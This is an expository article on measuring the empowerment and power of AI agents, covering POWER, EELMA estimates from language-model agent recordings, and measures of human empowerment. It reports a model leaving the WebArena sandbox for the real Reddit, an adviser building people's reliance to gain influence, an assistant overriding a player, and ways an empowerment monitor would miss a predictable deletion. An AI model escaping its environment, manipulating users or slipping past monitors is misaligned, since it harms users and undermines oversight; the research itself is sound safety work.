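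*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) discusses a closely related quantity, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. If we calculate it from the file agent's individual commands, an administrator that is certain to delete the database has an effective empowerment of 0, because its action is never in doubt. An administrator that picks one of its four commands at random has 1.5 bits, almost the maximum. Policy-relative POWER gave the random administrator the same score as an agent that can only read.

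Neither result is what a company would want from a measure of efficacy, because the input is a single command. Ji and colleagues instead use a skill as the input, meaning a whole way of behaving that someone can select. If an operator asks for one of the file store's three states, chosen at random, and the administrator always delivers it, the mutual information between the request and the result is 1.585 bits. For the random administrator, which ignores the request, the figure is 0 bits.

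Wilson and colleagues also warn that empowerment depends on how an evaluator encodes observations. The standard software version of the T-maze reports the agent's position, its reward and the cue separately, which gives 24 possible combinations. Going left and going right produce different observations because the agent ends up in different places. Empowerment is therefore at its maximum from the start, so visiting the cue can't raise it. They designed their simpler maze to avoid this.

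Tool-using agents are likely to have the same problem, because almost every call returns different text. If the evaluator uses the exact text as the output, two failed commands with different error messages count as two outcomes. Wilson and colleagues recommend using only the relevant parts of an observation, and suggest choosing those the agent has preferences about. An evaluator interested in efficacy could instead choose the parts that the people affected have preferences about. But the measure would then depend on values, and its main attraction was that it didn't need any.

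They also conclude that, for governance, external constraints work on agents with no empowerment, while agents with maximum empowerment need controls on their preferences. The maze offers little support for this, because one visit to the cue takes the agent from the intermediate level of empowerment to the highest without making the agent any harder to lock in the maze.

### Empowerment or POWER?

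Turner and colleagues argue that POWER measures control better than empowerment does. One of their objections is that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n. They give an environment in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows.

The same thing can happen in a file store. Suppose an agent in N must produce one of two drafts at the next step, and a script always returns the store to N one step later. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment over an odd number of steps, because the store then contains one of the two drafts, and 0 bits over an even number, because the store is then always in N. POWER does not alternate in this way. With uniform rewards, it approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

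Their other objection is that empowerment depends only on where the agent can be after n steps, not on how it gets there. Suppose a company publishes one notice today and another tomorrow, each with two possible texts. One agent can choose both texts separately. Another can choose only the first, which determines the second. Both agents have two possible outcomes today and two tomorrow, so their empowerment is 1 bit for either day. But if we draw a reward between 0 and 1 for each text, the agent that can choose both earns 1.33 on average over the two days, and the other earns 1.23.

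Turner and colleagues themselves suggest a good reply to both objections, which is to treat the whole trajectory (the sequence of states the agent passes through) as the channel's output, instead of the final state. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2005, writing that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the single reading. The agent that can choose both notices then has four trajectories and 2 bits of empowerment, while the other still has 1 bit. In the example with the two drafts, the agent gains 1 bit at every other step, so its empowerment per step settles at 1/2 bit.

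Ji and colleagues instead measure the state at a random time, continuing after each step with probability γ. The horizon therefore depends on the discount rate, as it does for POWER. With the two drafts, the result is γ/(1 + γ) bits, which also approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. With the notices, both agents still get the same score, because this version also measures the state at only one moment.

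Measuring whole trajectories has its own drawbacks. Over ten steps, the editor can choose between N and D each time, which gives 2¹⁰ trajectories and 10 bits. The administrator can do the same and can also delete at any point, which gives 2¹¹ − 1 trajectories and almost exactly 11 bits. An agent that can only wait or delete has 11 trajectories, or 3.46 bits, because it has no choices left after deleting. It scores far below the editor even though it is more dangerous.

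The choice also affects which of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's bands an agent falls into. The editor has 0.63 of the administrator's empowerment at any horizon when measured by final states, but 0.71 after two steps and 0.91 after ten when measured by trajectories. Looking one step further ahead can therefore move the editor from the intermediate band to the comprehensive one.

Even when measured over whole trajectories, empowerment counts control that doesn't help with any goal anyone has. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with three steps and one of four possible goals. One interface offers seven switches, and at each step the person can flip one of them or do nothing. That gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits, but the switches have nothing to do with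 the goals. Another interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That gives only 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits, so maximising empowerment would favour the switches, even though the second interface lets the person attain every goal with certainty.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that if someone can attain each of N mutually exclusive goals with certainty, their empowerment over trajectories is at least log₂ N. However, no amount of empowerment guarantees that the person can attain anything.

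They then compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states, where eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal. In these environments, their attainment score increases with the average chance of reaching a randomly chosen goal, which POWER also measures over one step if each goal rewards a single outcome. The rank correlation between this score and empowerment was 0.58, meaning the two agreed on which of two states was better about 79% of the time. The environments were favourable to empowerment because they contained nothing like the useless switches.

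Unreliable actions are one reason empowerment and POWER can give different rankings. The careless administrator from the section on POWER reaches its intended state 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. With the intended state as input and the actual state as output, its empowerment is only 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for a flawless editor. Yet the administrator has the higher policy-relative POWER, at 0.675 compared with 0.667. Errors reduce empowerment more because they make it harder to infer the intended state from the actual one. They reduce POWER only by the reward lost, and an error may still lead to a state with a reasonable reward.

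Ji and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a state with two reliable outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones but gives a lower average reward. They also prove that more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward an agent can get, if states are discrete and rewards are assigned without favoring any state. But this minimum doesn't determine which of two states gives the higher average reward, and the guarantee fails completely in continuous environments. For example, an agent that could set a thermostat to a million distinguishable values, all within a thousandth of a degree of each other, would have about 20 bits of empowerment but no useful control over the temperature.

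In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues raise a different objection, that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". This was a response to an earlier suggestion that designers could limit side effects by minimising an agent's empowerment. If the objection means that renaming or duplicating commands changes the score, it is wrong, because Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as one action. Adding a hundred synonyms for "edit" would leave the editor at 1 bit.

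The charge has more force against the choice of what counts as one action. Suppose an agent can change any of the 20 files in the larger store. If each call can change one file or none, there are 21 outcomes and the agent's one-step empowerment is 4.39 bits. If a single call can run a script that changes any combination of files, one-step empowerment is 20 bits, although the permissions are identical. The difference disappears over 20 steps, because an agent that changes one file per call can then also reach every combination. An evaluator could therefore fix the horizon in minutes rather than calls, so that scripts raise an agent's score only if they let it do more in the same time.

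## Estimating the empowerment of language model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly is feasible for the file agent, but not in environments as large as a tool-using agent's. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner therefore estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment, from recordings of what agents did. Their method, EELMA, needs only the text of the recordings. The paper's 2026 version, from the machine learning conference ICML, applies EELMA to two games, four websites and two kinds of customer service.

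### Effective empowerment

Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment depends on the policy the agent actually follows:

effective empowerment = the average, over the agent's steps, of log₂[P(s∗|s, a)/P(s∗|s)]

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, and s∗ is the state a random number of steps later. At each step, the chance of looking one step further is γ. P(s∗|s, a) is the probability of that later state given the current state and the action. P(s∗|s) is its probability given only the current state and how the agent usually chooses actions.

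The idea comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains a robot to help people by increasing the influence of their actions. The paper uses actual behaviour because researchers can sample what the current policy does but not what a better policy would have done.

The same paper links effective empowerment to a minimum average reward, much as Ji and colleagues do for empowerment. The result requires that rewards are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, the agent favours better actions according to a specific formula, and γ is close to 1. Song and colleagues rely on this result when they propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for average performance across many goals. The goals people give a web agent are far from evenly spread over all possible web pages, so the case for the measure rests mainly on experiments.

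### From text to bits

EELMA first draws triples from the recordings. Each triple consists of the text of a state, the action the agent took there, and a later state from the same recording. On a website, the state is a simplified text version of the page.

An embedding model then turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a small network compresses each list to 32 numbers. This is meant to let EELMA treat "agent is located at x=2, y=1" and "agent stands at x, y=2, 1" as the same state, whereas a program that counted exact strings would treat them as two.

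Next, EELMA trains two scores with a guessing game. A network receives a state and an action, along with 256 candidates for the later state. One candidate really followed, and the others come from other recordings. The network learns to give the real one the highest score. It also learns to play the game without seeing the action. With enough data and training, the two scores approach:

score with the action = log₂[P(s∗|s, a)/P(s∗)] + c₁

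score without the action = log₂[P(s∗|s)/P(s∗)] + c₂

P(s∗) is how common the later state is across all recordings, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(s∗) and leaves the logarithm in the definition, plus c₁ − c₂. EELMA's estimate is the average of this difference.

One example is the editor that tosses a coin in N and edits on heads, with a horizon of one step and the constants ignored. In this example, D makes up a quarter of all later states in the recordings. After an edit, D is certain, which is four times its usual frequency, so the score with the action is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Without knowing the action, D has a probability of 1/2 from N, which is twice its usual frequency, so the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The difference is 1 bit, which is the correct value.

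In practice the estimate can be wrong because the constants may not cancel exactly and because, with limited data, the network learns the probabilities only roughly. The guessing game can also be too easy. If the current page is from an online shop and nearly all the other candidates are from unrelated tasks, the network can pick out the right one without using the action, so training does little to teach it what the action adds.

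Mutual information is never negative, but Song and colleagues explain that their estimates of it can be, because they are averages of imperfect differences. The estimates can also be too high. Each guessing game gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true value. Song and colleagues describe the method as giving a lower bound, but in one of their own tests the estimate was 0.149 bits and the true value was 0.134.

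### Two games with known answers

That test used two games, Gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In Gridworld, an agent on a small grid moves itself or an adjacent box one cell at a time. The Tower of Hanoi had four disks on three rods, with only 81 possible arrangements because no disk may rest on a smaller one. Both games are small enough for a program to count how often each action led to each later state, which provides a true value for comparison. GPT-4o-mini played Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi.

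EELMA's estimates rose and fell with the counts across states. In Gridworld, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very little effective empowerment. It had more if there was a way out, and more still if it could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, states with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than states with all the disks in one stack, because they allowed more moves.

Song and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite every observation in varied wording, because real agents rarely see the same situation described in the same words. The table shows average effective empowerment in bits.

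| Game | True value | EELMA | Counting, reworded text | EELMA, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

Counting failed in both games when the text was reworded. EELMA still worked in Gridworld, but in the Tower of Hanoi its estimate was less than a tenth of the true value. Some of the rewording was poor, with one version describing disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". Even so, a company's file store is more like the Tower of Hanoi than Gridworld, because small differences in the text describing its state can matter a great deal.

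They also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate the empowerment of each state from a summary of the recordings. Its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they prompted it for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits.

After checking the estimator, they varied the agents. Most agents were prompted to write out their reasoning before each move. Without that instruction, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves were the same, so the score depends on skill as well as permissions. In the Tower of Hanoi, letting the agent remember its three previous steps raised the score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference for the Gemma and Llama models. Across these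 variations, agents with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward.

In these small games, the maximum empowerment the environment allowed could also be calculated. With more boxes on the grid or disks on the tower, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below this maximum, and their rewards fell too. No such maximum is available for a website, so an evaluator who sees a low score there can't tell whether the agent lacked options or failed to use them.

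### Four websites

WebArena is a set of websites, modelled on real ones, where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues used a copy of GitLab (a site for sharing code), a Reddit-style forum, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. Each model attempted about 105 tasks on the forum and 180 to 187 on each of the other sites. The researchers compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for a task the longer the agent takes to finish it.

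"Estimating the empowerment of language model agents" reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites and no relationship in the shop. The table gives each model's effective empowerment in bits, with the share of tasks it completed in brackets. The last two columns give linear correlations across the three models, calculated from the paper's averages, and the first of these columns reproduces the reported range.

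| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with share completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 (11%) | 0.51 (14%) | 0.38 (12%) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Forum | 0.42 (5%) | 0.71 (14%) | 0.39 (17%) | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.36 (9%) | 0.46 (15%) | 0.36 (17%) | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shop | 0.50 (16%) | 0.69 (13%) | 0.55 (15%) | −0.11 | −0.99 |

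Each correlation is calculated from three points. If the scores and rewards of three models were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of 0.83 or more would occur about one time in five. The three high correlations aren't independent, because they come from the same three models, and GPT-4o has the highest effective empowerment and the highest discounted reward on all three sites.

The correlation also depends on the choice of reward. On the forum, o3 completed more tasks than either of the other models but had the lowest effective empowerment. It took longer than GPT-4o to finish them, so its discounted reward was lower than GPT-4o's. The share of tasks completed is at least as relevant as discounted reward for judging what an agent can get done, and effective empowerment correlates much more weakly with it on two of the sites.

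Song and colleagues suggest that the shop is an exception because its tasks require reasoning about prices, so an agent could navigate the site well and still answer wrongly. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

A broader comparison adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, and pools all 16 combinations of model and website. Across these, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and discounted reward is only 0.39, which is not statistically significant with 16 points. Effective empowerment still correlated better with reward than five simpler statistics, including the variety of the agent's actions (0.09) and the length of its recordings (−0.12). This is some evidence that it measures more than how active an agent is. However, the claim in the ICML summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that effective empowerment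 "reliably predicts" performance is too strong.

### Errors that looked like control

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, also navigated to an address outside the WebArena test environment in 43 of its 106 forum recordings, more than twice as often as any other model. More than half of these visits were to the real Reddit, apparently because the model mistook it for the copy. It failed its tasks while doing this, but its effective empowerment was high because its actions took it to many different pages.

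Most of what the model gained by escaping the sandbox was things to look at rather than things to act on, so it is doubtful that this result counts as a success for the measure. EELMA's states are the pages an agent sees, so choosing what to read counts as control, as it did for the read-only agent that could open any of a thousand files. An agent that browses widely could get the same score as one that changes records all over a site.

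EELMA failed in a different way on τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks the order reversed, because the smaller models made up tool calls and each made-up call returned a different error message. The action therefore predicted the later text very well, and EELMA counted this as influence over the future.

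The concern about error messages in the previous section was therefore justified. The models completed only 3–7% of the retail tasks, and Song and colleagues accept that the estimates are unreliable when agents almost always fail. But evaluators would want to use a measure without goals when they have no success rate to show that the agents are failing. Using the company's records as the state, as the previous section suggested, would partly solve this, since a failed call leaves the records unchanged.

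The airline result looks better, but the right baseline for it is unclear. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts doing nothing as a correct refusal. The three Qwen2.5 models passed 28–34% of the airline tasks, which is less than an agent with an effective empowerment of 0 would have passed by doing nothing.

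Other results also suggest that pass rates in this range are a weak indication of ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, and o3 passed 20% while GPT-5 passed 30%. The set-up was different, but few people would consider Qwen2.5 as capable as GPT-5. Pooling the airline and retail results gives a rank correlation of 0.71 between effective empowerment and reward. This correlation is based on only six points and probably reflects mainly the difference between the two kinds of task, since the models' order is different in each.

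### Typing a password

*Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began as an attempt to measure power-seeking. Its project page predicted that an agent would show increased empowerment if it gained elevated system privileges, even if nobody had labelled this as something to watch for.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without that memory it failed all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini failed all 182.

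The experiment tests whether EELMA can detect an action that matters. When the researchers averaged the scores within each recording, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The experiment isn't an example of an agent seeking power, because the prompt gave the address of the page with the passwords and the agent needed to log in to do its task.

These scores apply to a particular action in a particular state. They average the same logarithm as before, but only over what follows that action, so they measure how much the action changes the agent's future from what usually happens in that state. Suppose an administrator in N deletes the database 1% of the time and otherwise waits. With a one-step horizon, deletion scores log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits and waiting scores 0.014 bits. A monitor set to flag high scores would catch the deletion immediately.

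It would also give 6.64 bits to a harmless edit that the agent made 1% of the time. If an administrator agent deleted the database every time it had the chance, deletion would score 0 because it would be completely predictable. An agent that always typed the right password would also score 0 for typing it. GPT-4o's valid passwords stood out partly because it made so many mistakes, with 244 valid entries and 265 invalid ones.

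The argument that a login gives the agent more options is about the change in effective empowerment from the state before the login to the state after it. The score for the act of typing is a different quantity, and it can be high even when typing gives the agent no new options. Valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords (0.448 bits compared with 0.210), although a username alone doesn't give access to anything. Usernames may score higher because an agent that types the right one usually goes on to type the right password, so the username predicts the login without causing it.

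### What an agent does and what it could do

Effective empowerment can never exceed the variety of the agent's own actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which applies the measure to people who write code with an assistant, sets out the reason:

I(a; s∗|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s, s∗) ≤ H(a|s)

H(a|s) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which action the agent will take in state s. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that remains after we see the later state. If H(a|s) is zero, the remaining uncertainty is also zero, and so is the difference.

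All the administrators in the next table have the same permissions and start in N. Each has a capacity of 1.585 bits over one step.

| Administrator's behaviour in N | Effective empowerment over one step |
|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 |
| Always deletes | 0 |
| Deletes 1% of the time, otherwise waits | 0.08 |
| Picks one of its four commands at random | 1.5 |
| Carries out a random request for N, D or X | 1.585 |

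The administrator that always waits scores the same as an agent that can only read. The one that deletes 1% of the time scores about a twentieth of its capacity, even though it has a 63% chance of destroying the database over 100 steps. With the random horizon that EELMA uses and γ = 0.9, its score falls further, to about 0.035 bits, because the agent may well delete the database at a later step anyway, so its current action makes less difference.

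Wilson and colleagues prefer potential to actual empowerment as a general measure for a similar reason. Training an agent to behave predictably reduces its effective empowerment, even if it keeps all its permissions. Refusing dangerous requests also reduces it, even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals.

The last row of the table also shows that much of the variety comes from users' requests. The administrator scores 1.585 bits because people ask for each of the three states equally often. If 98% of requests were for N, and 1% each for D and X, the agent would score 0.16 bits with the same tools, permissions and skill.

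Song and colleagues describe their measure as goal-agnostic, and the calculation never uses a reward or a record of success. But the recordings it uses come from agents with goals, such as reaching a random target square or arrangement of disks, or completing a WebArena task. The researchers also had language models write extra goals for the websites to make the recordings more varied. To compare two agents, an evaluator has to choose a mix of goals and give it to both, just as POWER requires choosing a reward distribution and attainable utility preservation requires choosing auxiliary goals.

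The estimate also depends on whether the text of the state includes the goal. If it does, the state leaves no uncertainty about a flawless administrator's action, so the administrator scores 0 for any mix of requests. The prompts for WebArena and the Tower of Hanoi put the goal next to the observation, so an evaluator could easily make this mistake by embedding the whole prompt.

Leaving the goal out causes a different problem. Unlike capacity, an estimate from recordings can reflect coincidence rather than control. For example, the previous section's read-only agent checks the forecast only on rainy days, which is when a colleague edits the draft. If it rains on half of all days and the state doesn't include the weather, the agent's action would perfectly predict whether the store ends up in D. A perfect estimate from EELMA would then be 1 bit over one step, even though the agent's capacity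 is 0.

Like the weather, a goal can make an action predict an outcome that the action doesn't cause. Suppose an operator asks the administrator either to delete the database or to leave it alone, and the agent always writes down its plan before acting. The note doesn't change the database, but it predicts what will happen as well as the deletion command does. EELMA would therefore attribute influence to the note, as it perhaps did to the username. An evaluator could avoid this by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one and recording what follows, though only in a sandbox.

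An agent with a low score may still be able to do a lot, and a high score doesn't prove that the agent's actions caused what followed. If the state records everything that influences both the agent and its surroundings, the true value of effective empowerment is a lower bound on the agent's maximum empowerment, though possibly a very loose one. The obvious way to tighten the bound is to give the agent a wide range of requests, including ones no legitimate user would make, and see which outcomes it can reliably produce, but that would make EELMA more like the capability tests it was meant to replace.

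### Newer agents and a later test

The models in these experiments are old. The newest one tested on the websites was o3, from April 2025, and no API model completed more than 17% of its tasks on any site. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have since completed over 71% of WebArena's tasks. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reports 74% for an agent using GPT-5.6-Luna on a sample of 100 tasks from a corrected version of the benchmark. On the newer *WebArena-Pro* (2026), agents using GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each complete 62.3% of the tasks. These agents also have better software around the model, so the figures don't compare the models alone.

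There appears to be no published EELMA estimate for any of these newer agents, and it's unclear what one would show. Among weak agents, higher effective empowerment may mostly reflect getting stuck less often, since a stuck agent repeats itself and its actions change little. A strong agent rarely gets stuck and may take the same efficient route every time. Its actions would then become easier to predict as it improved, so its effective empowerment could fall while its success rate rose. Testing strong and weak agents on the same mix of goals would settle whether this happens.

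The closest thing to an outside test of EELMA comes from robotics. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) adapted EELMA's approach to simulated robots and used it as one of four baselines for their own method. In a maze, and in an arena where a four-legged robot can push a ball, the adapted version gave reasonable but noisy estimates that captured only the coarser trends, though it did better than the other three baselines. The robots' actions were continuous movements, not text, so these results are little evidence of how well EELMA handles the text of a web page.

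Garg and colleagues warn that the empowerment of the current policy can be a very weak lower bound on the maximum, so their method searches for the maximum. It uses only recordings of earlier behaviour to learn 50 ways of behaving, adjusting them until each leads to a future that is easy to tell from the others. The resulting maps look sensible, with empowerment high at the maze's junctions and near the ball, low in dead ends, and close to zero at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the robot to a random place.

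One of their failed settings shows how easily recorded behaviour can hide an ability. In one set of recordings, robots near the ball nearly always dribbled it. When the researchers kept the method close to the recorded behaviour, the map showed a hole at the ball, where the robot had the most choice about what to do next. When they weakened this constraint, the map showed a peak there instead.

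## Measuring an agent by how it changes people's options

Suppose the read-only agent can also send messages to an employee who has administrator rights. The table of states and actions has no entry for persuading someone, so the agent keeps its read-only scores. But if the employee does whatever the agent recommends, the agent can get the database deleted as reliably as an administrator can. An evaluator could model the employee as part of the environment, but the agent's score would then depend on how the evaluator assumed the employee would respond.

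Treating people as part of the environment also hides what an agent takes from them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. Nothing breaks and someone could cancel any booking, but colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work. An alternative is to measure an agent by how much it changes what people can achieve.

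### An adviser with no permissions

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done without it. The paper defines the adviser's power as the largest change its messages can make to what happens, compared with having no adviser. Over one step, this equals ε if the adviser can recommend something the person wouldn't have done. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix puts all such advisers in the mediated column, but ε is lower for an agent whose advice people usually ignore than for one they obey.

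The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose the employee wants the draft in place, with a reward of 1 for each step in D and γ = 0.9. Working alone from N, the employee can collect 9. If the employee follows 10% of the advice and the adviser always recommends deletion, this falls to 4.3, because the small risk of deletion recurs at every step. Oberman counts the loss even if the adviser never gives such advice, which suits a measure of what an agent could do.

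Reliance can also grow:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.05 and reliance doesn't fade, an employee who starts by following 10% of the advice will follow 68% of it after twenty messages. An adviser rewarded for approval has a reason to build reliance if the interaction lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A test at deployment could therefore miss most of the influence an agent will eventually have.

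The model holds fixed what people do when they don't follow the advice, so they can't use a message to form their own plan. For example, a driver can't infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. The model also excludes an employee reporting the agent for suggesting deletion.

### Giving the person more control

Empowerment can also be measured for a person, with the person's actions as the input to the channel. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants by adding the person's weighted empowerment to the assistant's reward. This method doesn't require the assistant to know what the person wants.

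In one gridworld, heavy blocks surround a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials. Another assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements. When it had two candidate goals and one was correct, it also always succeeded, in about half as many steps. When the true goal was missing from its list, its success rate fell to 55%, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal.

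The empowerment calculation assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring space, but made no assumption about which one they would choose. This is reasonable for a small grid. In an office, assuming that employees can take any available action would count commands they have never heard of among their options.

Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The assistant shared the controls but couldn't see the site. Because exact empowerment would have taken too long to compute, they gave the assistant an extra reward for the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random sequences of actions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this assistant, compared with 17% with one trained without the extra reward.

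However, the spread measured what the lander could do, no matter who was steering, so a score intended to protect people's control could rise while the assistant took control away. When the researchers gave the score too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. Even at the chosen weight, players' ratings of their own control were not significantly higher once the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions.

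### Where a coding assistant should stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a large block of code containing one wrong assumption, which the programmer must find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

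The argument starts from the bound described in the previous section, that an action's effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. If anyone could predict the next line of code, the programmer exerts little influence by typing it. The assistant should therefore write the predictable text and leave the rest to the programmer.

To make a training example, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that actually followed, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation for which:

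−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

The probability of the whole continuation must be above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold unrelated to Oberman's η. Suppose a programmer is writing a clean-up script for the file store. The model gives a probability of 0.95 to a loop over the files, 0.9 to a line that checks each file's age, and 0.5 to a command that archives old files instead of deleting them. The running product is 0.95, then 0.86, then 0.43. With η = 0.32, it must stay above 0.80, so the continuation ends just before the choice between archiving and deleting.

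This method needs only text, not user ratings or a list of goals. But it measures how predictable a choice is, not how much it matters. So the assistant would stop even before an unusual variable name, and it would fill in the deletion of old files if nearly every clean-up script in the data deleted them. The method also assumes that the programmer would have written the same text without help.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with language models playing the programmer, on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code. The table shows the share of problems solved. The alternatives were untrained assistants and ones trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

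| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: new method | Best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: new method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method came first in every case, but the size of its lead depended on which model simulated the programmer. For Qwen3-8B, the lead shrank from nearly 8 percentage points to 2, about the size of the standard error. Gemma accepted the new method's suggestions more often than any other assistant's, while Llama accepted suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens more often than the new method's.

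In the study with real people, 18 participants worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used the new method, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher running the session knew which was which.

| Result | New method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
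| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is fairly clear for such a small study (p = 0.015), but the other figures are less favourable to the new assistant than they look. Participants accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the other. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants later deleted 22% of the new assistant's text and 16% of the other's. The study used η = 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above 1/16. At that setting, the new assistant would have written the archive command in the clean-up script, so the study is weak evidence that people want an assistant to stop at such decisions.

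Neither test shows that the assistant increased what programmers could achieve. The simulations don't include a programmer working alone, and the human study's published comparisons are between the two assistants. To measure an agent's effect on people's options, an evaluator would need to give people the same varied set of tasks with and without the agent.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

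Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power directly through goals:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (the probability that the person attains the goal)²

Two goals that a person can attain with certainty give 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. Suppose an employee with administrator rights might want the file store to be in N, D or X at the end of the day:

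| What the agent does in N | Employee's power |
|---|---|
| Waits or edits | 1.585 bits |
| Makes the employee's commands fail one time in five | 1.19 bits |
| Deletes the database | 0 bits |
| Locks the employee out | 0 bits |

The measure in the last row corrects a serious fault in attainable utility preservation, which may give no penalty to an agent that locks everyone else out. But the score also depends on what the agent does later. If the agent carried out every request from the locked-out employee, the employee would still have 1.585 bits, provided they knew they could ask.

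The calculation therefore needs a model of how people behave for each possible goal. In the 2025 version, people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid, which gives the AI a reason to make promises. Its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), takes the model of behaviour as given. People can respond to what the AI has done, but not to plans they haven't seen.

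Small changes to this model can greatly change how many options an AI offers. Heitzig and Potham use a number β to represent how reliably people choose, and calculate that an AI maximising a person's power would offer them about e^β − 1 options, or about 6 if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3. Empowerment would always be higher with more options, because it doesn't include the risk of overwhelming people.

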